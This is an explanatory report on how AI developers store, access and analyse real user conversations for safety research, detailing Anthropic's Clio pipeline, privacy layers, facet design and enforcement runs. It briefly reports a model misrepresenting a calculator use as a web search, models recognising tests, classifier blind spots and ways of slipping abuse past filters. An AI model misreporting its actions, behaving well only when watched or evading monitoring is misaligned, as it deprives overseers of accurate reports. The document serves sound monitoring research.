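# Real conversations with AI systems as data for safety research

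## What conversation data are and who can see them

Companies that run AI chat systems, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, keep records of what users write and how the systems reply. Users' conversations with a released system, as opposed to tests, are called its production traffic. Safety researchers study this traffic to learn how often, in ordinary use, a model misleads someone, breaks its developer's rules or gives help it should have refused.

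A raw conversation is the full text of what a user and a model wrote to each other. An aggregate release gives counts and descriptions of groups of conversations, such as the share about programming, but not the conversations themselves. Developers hold the raw text. Nearly everyone else works from aggregates or from public sets of transcripts such as WildChat, which was collected by offering people free access to AI assistants.

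### What a developer stores

Suppose someone with a personal ChatGPT account uploads a letter from a landlord and asks whether a rent increase is lawful. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, updated in September 2026, the company collects the question and the file, along with the IP address, browser, device, country and time of the request. The account holds a name, contact details, a date of birth and any payment information. If the user has connected another service to ChatGPT, the company can also collect data from that service.

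The record of a conversation can contain much more from the model than the answer on the screen. Many models write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they reply. Many also call tools to search the web, run code or open files. In agentic use, where the model carries out many steps with tools instead of only replying, one task can involve hundreds of tool calls, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Anyone who reads only the messages in such a record misses most of what the model did. OpenAI also relies on reasoning traces to detect some kinds of misbehaviour, and warns that it may miss them if future models' reasoning is harder to read.

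Developers also record the results of safety classifiers, which are automatic filters that flag or block conversations thought to break the rules. OpenAI's logs for its API, the interface through which programmers send requests from their own software, may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. A flag alone is weak evidence that a conversation broke the rules. In *Clio*, the paper that introduced Anthropic's tool for using a model to summarise many conversations, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) found that the company's classifiers often flagged people who wanted help with a résumé.

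A grader is a model instructed to decide whether a response shows a given kind of misbehaviour. Researchers run it over a sample they have chosen. The misbehaviour rate is the share of those responses that a fixed grader marks as showing that misbehaviour. Classifiers are used mainly for enforcement, so a count of their flags is a poor substitute for this rate.

### Settings and contracts

Whether a researcher may study a user's conversation depends first on the user's settings. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. Since autumn 2025, Anthropic has let its consumer users choose whether it trains on their conversations, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

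The same setting can determine which conversations a safety study includes. OpenAI's forecasting work analysed about 1.3 million conversations, all from users who allow their data to be used for model improvement. Anthropic has been less restrictive with aggregate research. Tamkin and colleagues relied on a provision of its privacy policy that permits analysis of aggregated and anonymised interactions. In a 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic limited its sample from Claude Code, its programming agent, to users who had opted in to model improvement. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports no such limit for ordinary chats.

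Retention rules determine how long conversations are available to study. The table lists the rules for personal accounts, taken from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and OpenAI's consumer help page and privacy policy. Several of these rules involve de-identification, which means removing names, account numbers and similar details, though people may still be recognisable afterwards.

| Personal accounts | Anthropic | OpenAI |
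|---|---|---|
| Chats the user deletes | Gone from storage within 30 days, with exceptions for law, disputes and policy violations | Gone within 30 days, with exceptions for law and security and for copies already de-identified and detached from the account |
| Chats the user allows for model improvement | De-identified copies for up to 5 years | De-identified copies can outlast deletion |
| Private mode | Incognito chats: no use for model improvement | Temporary chats: no use for model improvement while temporary; possible safety copy for up to 30 days |
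| Rule-breaking | Text of flagged chats for up to 2 years, classifier scores for up to 7 | Possible longer retention of banned content or data from banned accounts |

Under these rules, deletion removes ordinary chats but leaves many flagged ones, so a misbehaviour rate calculated from an archive of old conversations could be too high. Flagged conversations can also remain in use after a user opts out. In May 2026, ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to documents such as privacy policies, recorded a clause in Anthropic's policy that lets the company use them to improve its models, including for AI safety research, despite the opt-out.

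Business data are governed by a contract instead of these settings. A company that buys Claude's Team or Enterprise plan is the legal controller of its employees' data, and Anthropic processes the data on that company's instructions. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI trains on business data by default. Owners of an Enterprise plan can choose a retention period of at least 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*. Anthropic normally deletes API data within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*, and OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for API traffic for up to 30 days. Both companies can keep data longer to meet legal duties or enforce their rules.

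Some customers go further and negotiate zero data retention, a contract under which the developer does not keep their conversations. In 2026 both companies began to modify this arrangement for their strongest models. From 9 June Anthropic required 30 days' retention for what it calls Mythos-class models, even from customers with zero retention. Anthropic explained in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. A filter that checks each request and then discards it cannot connect them.

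Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found retention hard to accept. In September Anthropic announced a compromise in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Records can stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic, and warnings go to the customer's own staff. The company planned to introduce the system in phases from later that autumn, and gave eligible customers zero retention on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 in the meantime.

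OpenAI's counterpart is Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) described a design in which OpenAI receives a narrowly defined safety signal but not the prompts and responses behind it. OpenAI now lists the system among its options for API customers. It also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models. If it does so to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may read the content that classifiers flag.

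The new arrangements change little for research. The developer gets warnings about misuse, but most business conversations remain outside the samples that safety researchers study. Tamkin and colleagues left business customers out of their published results, and Anthropic left them out of its pilot with outsiders, which limits how far either set of results can be generalised.

### Who may read what

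Safety staff have the widest access. Tamkin and colleagues report that a few designated members of Anthropic's Trust and Safety team may read flagged conversations in a secure environment. The team also has its own version of Clio, which Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights. This version's results can be traced to individual accounts, as the company acknowledges in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* Anthropic records every access to business data retained under the June rule in a log that reviewers cannot alter.

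OpenAI permits authorised staff and contractors to read user content to investigate abuse or security incidents, support users and fix faults, handle legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, improve models. A person may therefore read an ordinary chat even if no classifier has flagged it.

Researchers at AI companies mostly see less than the full conversations. When Anthropic's staff use Clio for research, they have no access to raw conversations. They see clusters of similar conversations, each with a title and description written by a model. OpenAI also used an automated pipeline for its forecasting study. It removed identifying details before the analysis and published only aggregate findings.

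People do read some of the conversations, however. To find out whether Clio's summaries were accurate, Tamkin and colleagues had people compare 200 real conversations with Claude's summaries of them. Half the conversations were a random sample and half came from flagged traffic. The reviewers judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Only a developer can arrange such a check on its own traffic, and every later study that uses Clio depends on this one.

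Outside researchers have occasionally studied conversation data by invitation. In spring 2026, a laboratory at Stanford University, another at the University of Oxford, and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies of Claude conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the arrangement. Each group chose the questions for a sample of roughly 250,000 conversations, and Anthropic ran the analysis on its own servers. The groups received cluster descriptions and counts but not the text, so they could not read any conversations to check whether a badly worded question had put them in the wrong category.

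The public sees what developers publish. After the pilot, Anthropic released the exact outputs its partners had received, so anyone can now download everything the invited researchers saw. The researchers' advantage over the public was that they chose the questions.

Some people who can read conversations fall outside this order. A company's ChatGPT administrators may read its employees' chats, and governments can obtain records through legal process, as OpenAI sets out in its policy. Under Anthropic's new business safeguards, the people who review a warning work for the customer.

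### Why safety researchers want real traffic

One reason to study real conversations is to measure how often faults occur. A developer who wants to know whether a model lies about using its tools can write a thousand prompts designed to provoke the lie and count the failures. This is a useful stress test, but the prompts don't represent what users typically write, so the count is a poor estimate of how many users will encounter the lie. A random sample of production traffic gives a direct estimate of how often the model misbehaves. If a grader flags 10 of 100,000 sampled responses, the estimated rate is 0.01%, subject to the grader's mistakes.

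Random sampling often misses very rare faults. If a fault occurs with probability *p* in each conversation, the chance that a random sample of *n* conversations contains no case of it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*np*). A sample of one million conversations will miss a fault that occurs once in ten million about 90% of the time. OpenAI does not expect its forecasting method to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. For rare and severe failures, the company still relies on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

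Researchers also want to find faults that nobody thought to test for. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and someone has to imagine a problem before writing tasks about it. Red-teamers can improvise, but they also start from their own ideas of what might go wrong. In traffic from GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that the model had been using a web browsing tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search, which benchmark writers would probably not have thought to test for.

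The third attraction of real conversations is that they provide test material that does not look like a test. Models can often recognise that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and a safety test is worthless if the model behaves well only during tests. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify samples as real use or evaluation. The model labelled 5.4% of real production traffic as evaluation, and 5.1% of the material that OpenAI had made by replaying real conversations with a newer model. For traditional test sets made up mostly of synthetic examples, the figure was close to 100%. The advantage comes from the realistic context, so a conventional test built from production data can have it too.

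A conversation record ends when the user stops typing, and it does not show what the user intended or did next. For this reason, Tamkin and colleagues recommend complementing Clio with user surveys, among other methods. Surveys are a weak way to count model faults, because people who have been misled by a model do not know they have anything to report.

### Four obstacles to using the data

Tamkin and colleagues named four obstacles that had kept developers from analysing their traffic and sharing the results. First, users confide sensitive personal and business information. In a sample of raw Claude conversations, an automated check found that about 10% contained details that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. Second, reviewing conversations is repetitive, and some of the content is distressing. Third, usage data can reveal a company's customer base to competitors,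 which gives the company a reason to withhold the data even when publishing it would serve the public. Fourth, users send millions of messages a day, far more than any human team could read.

Having a model read the conversations does much to solve the problem of scale, at an estimated cost of $48.81 per 100,000 conversations in 2024, and spares human reviewers most of the strain. Privacy is harder to protect, because the sensitive text still passes through the system and the developer must make sure that none of it appears in the summaries. Commercial secrecy has no technical remedy. Even in the pilot, where partners were free to publish inconvenient findings, Anthropic kept the right to review their work for its confidential information.

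## How to summarise private conversations without reading them

Clio spares analysts from reading conversations by having one model read each conversation and write a short answer to a question about it. Software groups similar answers, and another model gives each group a title and description. Tamkin and colleagues published the prompts and most of the settings, so anyone with a collection of conversations can build a similar tool.

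### Sampling conversations and asking questions

The way conversations are sampled affects the results. For their general survey of Claude's uses, Tamkin and colleagues picked one million conversations at random, so short and long conversations were equally likely to be selected. For their comparison of languages, they picked model responses at random and kept the latest one from each conversation. This method selects long conversations more often because they contain more responses, so a topic that produces long conversations, as roleplay might, would look more common in the sample.

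Analysts can narrow the sample with a screener, a yes-or-no question that a model answers about every conversation. In the months before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used one to keep only conversations that related, even loosely, to US politics or voting.

A facet is a question answered about every conversation in the study. Code can answer some facets, such as how many turns the conversation had, and a model answers the rest. Software tallies the answers that are numbers or choices from a fixed list. An open-ended facet, such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?", produces a sentence or two for each conversation, and these sentences need grouping.

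Clio applies its first privacy layer when a model summarises each conversation. The prompt tells the model to omit names, locations, contact details and all other proper nouns, and to answer in at most two sentences. In one example from WildChat, a user wanted a caption for a video about why local small businesses should use video marketing. Clio's summary described a request for a caption about the benefits of digital marketing for small businesses, which kept the gist but replaced "video" with the broader "digital".

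### Grouping the answers

To group sentences by meaning, Clio first converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The numbers work like map coordinates, placing similar sentences close together. Clio's embeddings have 768 numbers each, but the invented example below uses two to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Account | User's message | Facet answer | Embedding |
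|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Can Harbour Lettings put my rent up twice in a year? | Check whether a rent increase is lawful | (1, 8) |
| 2 | B | Write to my landlord, Mr Okafor, about the damp | Draft a complaint to a landlord | (2, 9) |
| 3 | C | Priya moved out. Who pays her half of the rent? | Settle who owes rent after a flatmate leaves | (2, 7) |
| 4 | D | How do I get my deposit back? | Recover a tenancy deposit | (1, 9) |
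| 5 | E | What does clause 14 of my lease mean? | Explain a clause in a lease | (3, 8) |
| 6 | B | Mr Okafor hasn't answered. What now? | Follow up a complaint to a landlord | (2, 8) |
| 7 | F | Can they evict me for keeping a cat? | Check whether a pet can lead to eviction | (3, 7) |
| 8 | G | Plan winter feed for our 40 alpacas | Plan winter feed for alpacas | (8, 2) |
| 9 | G | Which of our alpacas should we breed? | Choose alpacas for breeding | (7, 2) |
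| 10 | H | What should we charge for fleece at Portree market? | Set a price for alpaca fleece | (9, 2) |
| 11 | G | One of the alpacas has mites | Treat an alpaca for mites | (8, 1) |
| 12 | H | Write an advert for six of our alpacas | Write an advertisement for alpacas | (8, 3) |

Clio then groups the embeddings with k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts points into *k* groups, with *k* chosen by the analyst. The algorithm starts with *k* provisional centres and assigns each point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats both steps until no point changes group. Each step reduces or leaves unchanged the total squared distance between the points and their centres, Σ‖*x*ᵢ − *μ*₍c(i)₎‖², where *μ*₍c(i)₎ is the centre of the group containing *x*ᵢ.

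Suppose *k* is 2 and the algorithm happens to start with centres at conversations 1 and 7, which are at (1, 8) and (3, 7). Conversations 1, 2, 4 and 6 are closer to the first centre, and all the others, including those about alpacas, are closer to the second. Averaging each group moves the centres to (1.5, 8.5) and (6, 4). Conversations 3, 5 and 7 are now closer to the first centre, so they switch. The centres move again, to (2, 8) and (8, 2), and after that nothing changes. The result is a cluster of seven conversations about renting and a cluster of five about alpacas.

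K-means puts every conversation in a cluster, so an unusual one goes into the closest cluster even if it fits poorly. Tamkin and colleagues say that their method groups rare topics poorly, but they found that k-means worked surprisingly well on conversations, whose topics blend into one another. They adjust *k* to the size of the sample and sometimes use many thousands of clusters. They keep the exact values secret because an organised group of abusers could use them to estimate how much traffic it could send without forming its own cluster.

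### Dropping small clusters and describing the rest

The second privacy layer is the aggregation threshold, the minimum number of accounts and conversations a cluster must have for Clio to keep it. Suppose the minimum in the example is five conversations and four accounts. The renting cluster has seven conversations from six accounts, so Clio keeps it. The alpaca cluster has enough conversations, but they come from only two accounts, so Clio drops it. G and H may well be partners on one farm, and a description of their breeding, prices and sales could reveal their business to a neighbour.

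The real minimum cluster size is less clear. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of a cluster too small to keep. When Anthropic announced Clio, the software developer Simon Willison reported a goal of at least 1,000 users per cluster. The 2026 pilot with outside researchers cannot have applied that goal throughout, because many of its clusters must have had far fewer than 1,000 users. The Stanford team received 61 clusters describing high-stakes tasks, drawn from 19,447 conversations, an average of 319 per cluster (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, 2026).

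Anthropic merges some clusters that are too small to publish alone. The alpaca conversations might reappear in a broader cluster about farm animals if other accounts had asked about sheep. Thresholds also remove rare but serious events, such as a single case of extreme misuse, so Anthropic's enforcement staff use a version without thresholds or the final audit.

For each cluster, a stronger model then writes a name of at most ten words and a two-sentence description. It works from 50 random summaries in the cluster and the 50 outside summaries closest to the cluster's centre. The outside summaries help the model find a name that distinguishes the cluster from its neighbours. "Advise tenants on rent, deposits and disputes" would suit the example better than "Answer legal questions". Anthropic again instructs the model to leave out private information, which is the third privacy layer.

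In the fourth layer, a model audits each name and description and rates it from 1 to 5. A text that could identify a person or a small number of people gets a 1, and one that could identify a particular company, school or community gets a 2. A text that might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people gets a 3, which Tamkin and colleagues accept. The scale measures whether a reader could identify someone, not how sensitive the subject is. One example in the auditor's prompt describes a user's severe suicidal thoughts and gets a 5, because nothing in it points to a particular person.

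### Building a hierarchy and exploring it

A large run can produce thousands of clusters, too many to read, so Clio groups them into broader categories. The analyst chooses the number of levels, *L*, and roughly how many top categories there should be, *n*_top. If there are *n*_base base clusters, each level has about (*n*_top / *n*_base)^(1/(*L*−1)) times as many clusters as the one below. For 1,000 base clusters, 10 top categories and three levels, the ratio is (10/1,000)^(1/2), or one tenth, so the middle level has about 100 clusters.

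To build each new level, Clio uses k-means to divide the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40, because a full list might not fit in the model's input. The model proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, then removes duplicates across neighbourhoods. It assigns each cluster to the category that fits best, with the categories listed in random order so that their position does not influence the choice. Finally, it renames each category to match the clusters assigned to it. The WildChat request for a caption ended up in a cluster about social media captions, which was placed in a category for social media content within a broader one for digital marketing.

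The prompts for this step include a slight preference for names that "clearly describe harmful behavior". This helps staff who are looking for abuse, but it can make a cluster sound worse than a typical conversation in it.

Anthropic's analysts explore the result as a map or a tree. They can colour the clusters by another facet, for example to find topics where Claude often refuses requests. Outside researchers receive the underlying numbers. Shao and colleagues obtained 891 clusters, each with its size, description and the distribution of every facet within it, plus tables crossing each pair of facets. From these they could calculate that conversations about high-stakes tasks averaged 12.4 turns, against 6.5 for tasks with no lasting consequences. The tables cannot show whether the same holds within programming alone, because that would require crossing three facets.

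### How accurate and private the results are

The main test of Clio's accuracy used conversations whose topics were known in advance. Tamkin and colleagues chose 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude invent narrower topics within them and write 19,476 synthetic conversations in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without seeing the categories, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with the 5% expected from random guessing.

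Accuracy was similar across the 15 languages, from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. It fell to 84% on a parallel set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects in 18 categories. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness, which affected both the summaries and the synthetic conversations. Some categories, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices, also overlapped.

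These conversations were easier to sort than real ones, because each was written to fit one topic. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of real Claude chats span several topics, and Clio can put each conversation in only one cluster. The test also gave Clio the correct list of broad categories. When Clio generated its own categories, they were mostly sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics in a category that also covered fixing technology problems.

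Human reviewers checked 5,904 assignments of real conversations to 183 clusters and found that on average 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. The mistakes were often subtle, such as a request to analyse a stock in a cluster about business case studies. When reviewers compared summaries with the real conversations, most of the errors they found came from long conversations with several requests. The model sometimes left out some of the requests and typically kept the more harmful ones. A safety researcher who relies on such summaries may therefore see a harmful request but miss the ordinary requests around it.

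*CALLIOPE* (2026) presents a way to summarise AI use without embeddings and includes tests that do not need known topics. In one test, a model is given several summaries from the same cluster and one from elsewhere, and must find the odd one out. If it succeeds no more often than chance, the cluster probably has no common theme. In another, the model must match a set of summaries to the right cluster description. Both tests need summaries of individual conversations. The outside researchers in Anthropic's pilot did not receive these, so they could have run the tests only on public data.

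Tamkin and colleagues found it hard to apply differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what is published, to written descriptions, so they relied on testing. They ran the automated auditor on a sample of 5,000 conversations at three stages. It gave a score of 1 or 2 to about 10% of the raw conversations and about 1.5% of the summaries. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

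The result depends on how well the auditor detects private information. On a test set of 1,237 cluster descriptions, about half of which contained invented private details, the auditor was right 98% of the time. But Anthropic also uses this auditor as the last privacy layer, so any kind of identifying detail it misses would escape both the filter and the evaluation.

Having a model read the conversations accounts for most of the cost. Of the estimated $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, $45.00 was for extracting one open-ended facet, $3.75 for describing clusters and $0.06 for the hierarchy. Tamkin and colleagues assumed an average of 1,000 tokens (words and word fragments) per conversation. Each additional question adds to the cost if the model has to reread the conversation to answer it. Long agentic records would also cost far more than ordinary chats.

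### How to write a good facet

All of these steps depend on the question the model is asked about each conversation. If the model must always answer, it will do so even when the conversation contains no evidence. Anthropic gives the example of a facet about users' attitudes to running. If a user only wants book recommendations, the model may conclude that this person dislikes running and prefers to sit still.

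For safety research, this error is especially damaging when the question is about faults. A model asked to criticise every conversation will find something to criticise in each, including those where the assistant did nothing wrong. Clustering then turns these answers into what looks like a catalogue of widespread failures. The remedy is to allow the answer "nothing notable", or to filter the conversations before asking for details. For example:

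| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Bad question | What mistake did the assistant make in this conversation? |
| Repair: screener, asked about every conversation | Did the assistant state something false, ignore an instruction or misreport what it had done? Answer "yes" only if the conversation shows this. Otherwise answer "no". |
| Repair: facet, asked only after a "yes" | In one sentence, what did the assistant get wrong? |

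The screener gives the researcher a proportion to report, and the open-ended facet shows what kinds of mistakes that proportion includes. Anthropic likewise recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is and open-ended clusters to understand what each category includes. Cluster sizes are a poor measure of prevalence, partly because two runs on the same data produce different clusters.

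Even a corrected screening question can mislead when the mistakes it screens for are rare. Suppose 2% of conversations contain a real mistake, and the screener flags all of them but also wrongly flags 3% of the others. It then flags 4.94% of all conversations, and about 60% of those contain no mistake. Researchers should therefore read a sample of the flagged conversations, if permitted to, before reporting the proportion that contain mistakes.

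The Stanford study shows how much an option to decline can matter. Shao and colleagues had the model rate how serious the consequences of each user's task were. They defined four levels with examples, and had the model consider whether the outcome could be undone, who would see it and how much harm an error could do. They also offered "not applicable" for casual chat and questions with no task behind them. The model chose it for 34% of conversations, which would otherwise have received meaningless ratings.

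Letting the model leave a conversation unrated also changes the denominator. The model placed 56% of the conversations it could rate in the upper two levels, "consequential" and "high stakes", which is about 37% of all conversations. Anthropic (2026) nevertheless summarised the result as "over half of Claude conversations".

Asking a model about the same thing in two ways checks whether its answers are consistent. When the model rated stakes on four levels, it put 12% of the rated conversations in the top level, or about 7.9% of the whole sample. A separate yes-or-no screener for high-stakes tasks passed 7.8%. The match suggests that the model applied the definition consistently, though it could have made the same errors both times.

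Testing the wording on public conversations catches many problems early. Shao and colleagues hand-labelled ten WildChat conversations for each facet and compared their labels with the model's. At first only 56% agreed, so they sharpened the definitions until all of them did. This evidence is weakened by the fact that they measured agreement on the same conversations they used to tune the definitions. Even on ten fresh conversations, a model that labels a facet correctly only 74% of the time would get a perfect score about once in twenty attempts.

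They then ran the facets on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether the answers varied enough to be useful. They measured this using normalised entropy, *H* / log *K*, where *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in category *i*, and *K* is the number of categories. It is 0 if every conversation gets the same answer and 1 if the answers are spread evenly. The question about consequences scored 0.75. A low score can identify a useless question, but a high score does not show that the answers are right, since labels assigned at random would also score close to 1. The trial also led the team to replace some five-point scales with six-point ones, because a model can default to the middle of a five-point scale.

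According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025), pilot runs for an earlier study of emotional conversations included many requests to write adverts for coaching businesses. These requests mention coaching but are not emotional conversations, so the team added a screener to exclude them. It also merged the psychotherapy and counselling categories because they overlapped too much to separate. Finally, it shuffled the order of the categories and let the model choose more than one for each conversation.

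The same team checked whether its categories had missed anything by separately asking a model whether each of 116,015 random conversations was emotionally significant to the user. Of those the model judged significant, 86% also fell into one of the study's six categories. Many of the rest concerned medical information, dreams or poetry, which the team had deliberately left out.

Public data cannot catch every problem. Anthropic (2026) found that some of its outside partners' questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Anthropic's own researchers revise their questions many times over several weeks, but the partners could not, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Anthropic removed one facet from the Oxford group's results because its staff strongly suspected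 that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

### Which facets have been validated

The accuracy figures for Clio's summaries and clusters apply to facets about topics. Anthropic warns against citing them for facets about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions, which the 2024 study did not validate. The study also tested Claude's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how concerning a conversation was. On 200 conversations, these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with people's ratings, where 1 would mean that both put the conversations in the same order. This supports using the ratings to compare conversations, but not treating a particular score as a measure of harm.

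In a separate validation for the study of emotional conversations, three people labelled 100 conversations from users who had agreed to share data with Anthropic, for instance by submitting feedback. Claude's labels matched theirs on 93.9% of judgements about whether a conversation was mainly a request for written content, 84.3% about the type of emotional conversation, and 89.8% about Claude's own behaviour, specifically whether it had resisted or refused something the user said or asked for.

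A researcher needs to compare percentages like these with how common the behaviour is. If Claude resisted in one conversation in ten, a model that always answered "no" would agree with people about 90% of the time and never find a case. To rule this out, the researcher needs to know how many of the real cases the model found and how many of its "yes" answers were right.

The evidence on users' emotions is more indirect. The team tested its facet for positive and negative sentiment on two sets of film reviews, where it was right for 92.4% and 84.1% of reviews. On tweets, which it had to sort into positive, negative and neutral, it scored 67.6%, against 73.4% for the best published system. Anthropic concluded that the facet could track changes in tone within a conversation. The facet measures how people express themselves, which may differ from how they feel.

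Facets about model errors are among the most useful for safety research and the hardest to validate. Shao and colleagues report that hallucination, in which a model makes something up, caused the problem in 8.3% of the conversations where something hindered the user. They checked their method against human labels only on WildChat. A model that reads a transcript without looking anything up may also accept a false statement as true, especially if it would have made the same mistake.

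## How developers find misuse and harmful behaviour in their own traffic

Clio's privacy layers make its output suitable for sharing, but they also hide much of what an abuse investigator needs, such as which accounts are in a suspicious cluster, whether one person controls them and what their users wrote. Anthropic therefore runs Clio differently for enforcement, and outsiders have no equivalent of that setup.

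### Safety runs of Clio

A safety run summarises and groups conversations much as a research run does, but with only two of the four privacy layers. The comparison below follows Tamkin and colleagues.

| | Research run | Safety run |
|---|---|---|
| Small clusters | Dropped, or merged into larger ones | Kept |
| Final privacy audit of descriptions | Yes | No |
| Link to accounts | None | Staff can trace results to individual accounts |
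| Who sees the results | Researchers, and sometimes the public | A few authorised staff |
| Traffic in the 2024 work | Free and Pro chats | Also part of Anthropic's own API traffic, without some accounts such as trusted organisations with zero data retention |
| Next step after a suspicious cluster | More analysis of aggregates | Review of the conversations, then possibly a ban |

Imagine that 300 accounts each ask Claude for search keywords about garden furniture. A research run, which never shows the accounts, might report a harmless-looking cluster called "Generate keywords for furniture retailers". An investigator who can open the accounts might find that they all appeared in the same week and send the same requests in the same order, which is evidence of abuse.

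Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts that appear in a suspicious cluster. At the 3% error rate that reviewers found in Clio's clusters, banning every account in a cluster of 1,000 accounts with one conversation each would ban about 30 people whose conversations had been put in the wrong cluster. Staff therefore read the conversations before banning anyone.

Staff who can trace conversations to accounts could misuse that power. According to the press feature *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, besides access controls, Anthropic has an internal channel called Clio Alerts that posts automated notices of what each team is doing with Clio. Deep Ganguli, who leads the company's societal impacts research, told the reporter he often watches the channel.

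### Abuse that appears only as a pattern

Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases from 2024. In the first, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. In the second, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit roleplay. Anthropic does not usually ban someone for one such violation, but it removed these accounts because they were coordinated. In the third, the owners of several accounts with heavy traffic were reselling access to Claude without permission.

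A filter for repeated text would have missed several of these attempts because the requests varied in format. Clio grouped them by meaning. The reselling case also shows why a safety run keeps small clusters, since a handful of accounts can produce a lot of traffic and still fall below the aggregation threshold.

These cases show that the method can find networks, but not how many it misses. If an operator splits a task among several companies' models, each company sees only part of it. Tamkin and colleagues therefore warn that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

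Anthropic also uses safety runs when it does not know what to look for. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could control a computer desktop. Testers had tried to anticipate the risks, but nobody had yet seen the public use such a model. Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations in which it did this, ran Clio on a large sample of them and gave the results to the Trust and Safety team. The team refined its safety measures and acted against some accounts. Tamkin and colleagues do not describe the refinements, so outsiders cannot judge how much the monitoring improved the measures.

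Before the US elections that November, the team reviewed clusters of political conversations for harms it had not foreseen. Most were benign, such as explanations of the political system. Some led the team to run Clio again, read a limited set of conversations and, in certain cases, remove accounts. Most of the activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibited at the time. More alarming possibilities had motivated the monitoring, including impersonation of election officials and disinformation aimed at particular groups, but these did not make up most of what the team found.

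### Checking the classifiers

A developer can also use its traffic to find where its safety classifiers fail. Anthropic took a random sample of Claude.ai conversations and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet give each a concern score from 1 to 5. Clio grouped the conversations into clusters by topic, and the researchers compared each cluster's average concern score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

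Clusters with higher concern scores tended to have higher flag rates (*r* = 0.71). Concern scores account for about half of the variation in flag rates between clusters (*r*² ≈ 0.50), so the clusters where the two measures disagree are worth examining.

A cluster with many flags but little concern probably contains false positives. Besides the requests for help with résumés, the researchers found that the classifiers had flagged harmless questions about network security, chats about choosing a profile picture, and the combat statistics of creatures in Dungeons & Dragons, a fantasy roleplaying game. A filter can misclassify lists of weapons, attacks and damage as violent if it does not detect that they come from a game.

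Clusters with high concern and few flags suggest that the classifiers missed harmful conversations. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules also covered. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained roleplay on sensitive themes. Some of the unflagged conversations may have been within the rules, so the unflagged share is not a miss rate. Claude may also have refused, so a missing flag does not mean that it complied.

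Tamkin and colleagues treated the concern score as the correct answer, but another model produced it, so the correlation can't reveal harms that both that model and the classifiers miss. Both would score these conversations low, and nobody would investigate. Averaging by cluster also hides errors, because a classifier could flag the right proportion of a cluster but the wrong conversations within it. Anyone repeating the comparison should read a random sample of conversations that neither method flagged, as well as those on which the two methods disagree.

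According to the press feature, the classifiers had missed explicit stories and the search-engine spam network, and Anthropic stepped up its detection in response. Without error rates from before and after the change, outsiders cannot tell how well it worked.

### The values Claude expresses

Most people who receive a bad answer have broken no rule, so developers can learn little from enforcement data about how a model treats ordinary users. Anthropic's societal impacts team studies this with research runs and surveys. The team states on its web page, *Societal Impacts*, that its findings lead to changes in Claude's behaviour, new evaluations and product improvements. Outsiders can see such changes for some of the studies but not for others.

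In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) examined the values Claude expresses when it gives advice or an opinion. They started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and removed those that were purely factual, which left 308,210, or 44%. A model listed the values apparent in Claude's replies, such as clarity or harm prevention, which yielded 3,307 distinct values. The model also judged how Claude responded to the values users expressed. Claude strongly supported them in 28.2% of the conversations, reframed them in 6.6% and strongly resisted them in 3.0%.

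A low rate of resistance may mean that users seldom ask for anything objectionable, or that Claude is too agreeable. Claude also did the labelling, so training that favours helpfulness could have made it more likely to label replies as helpful.

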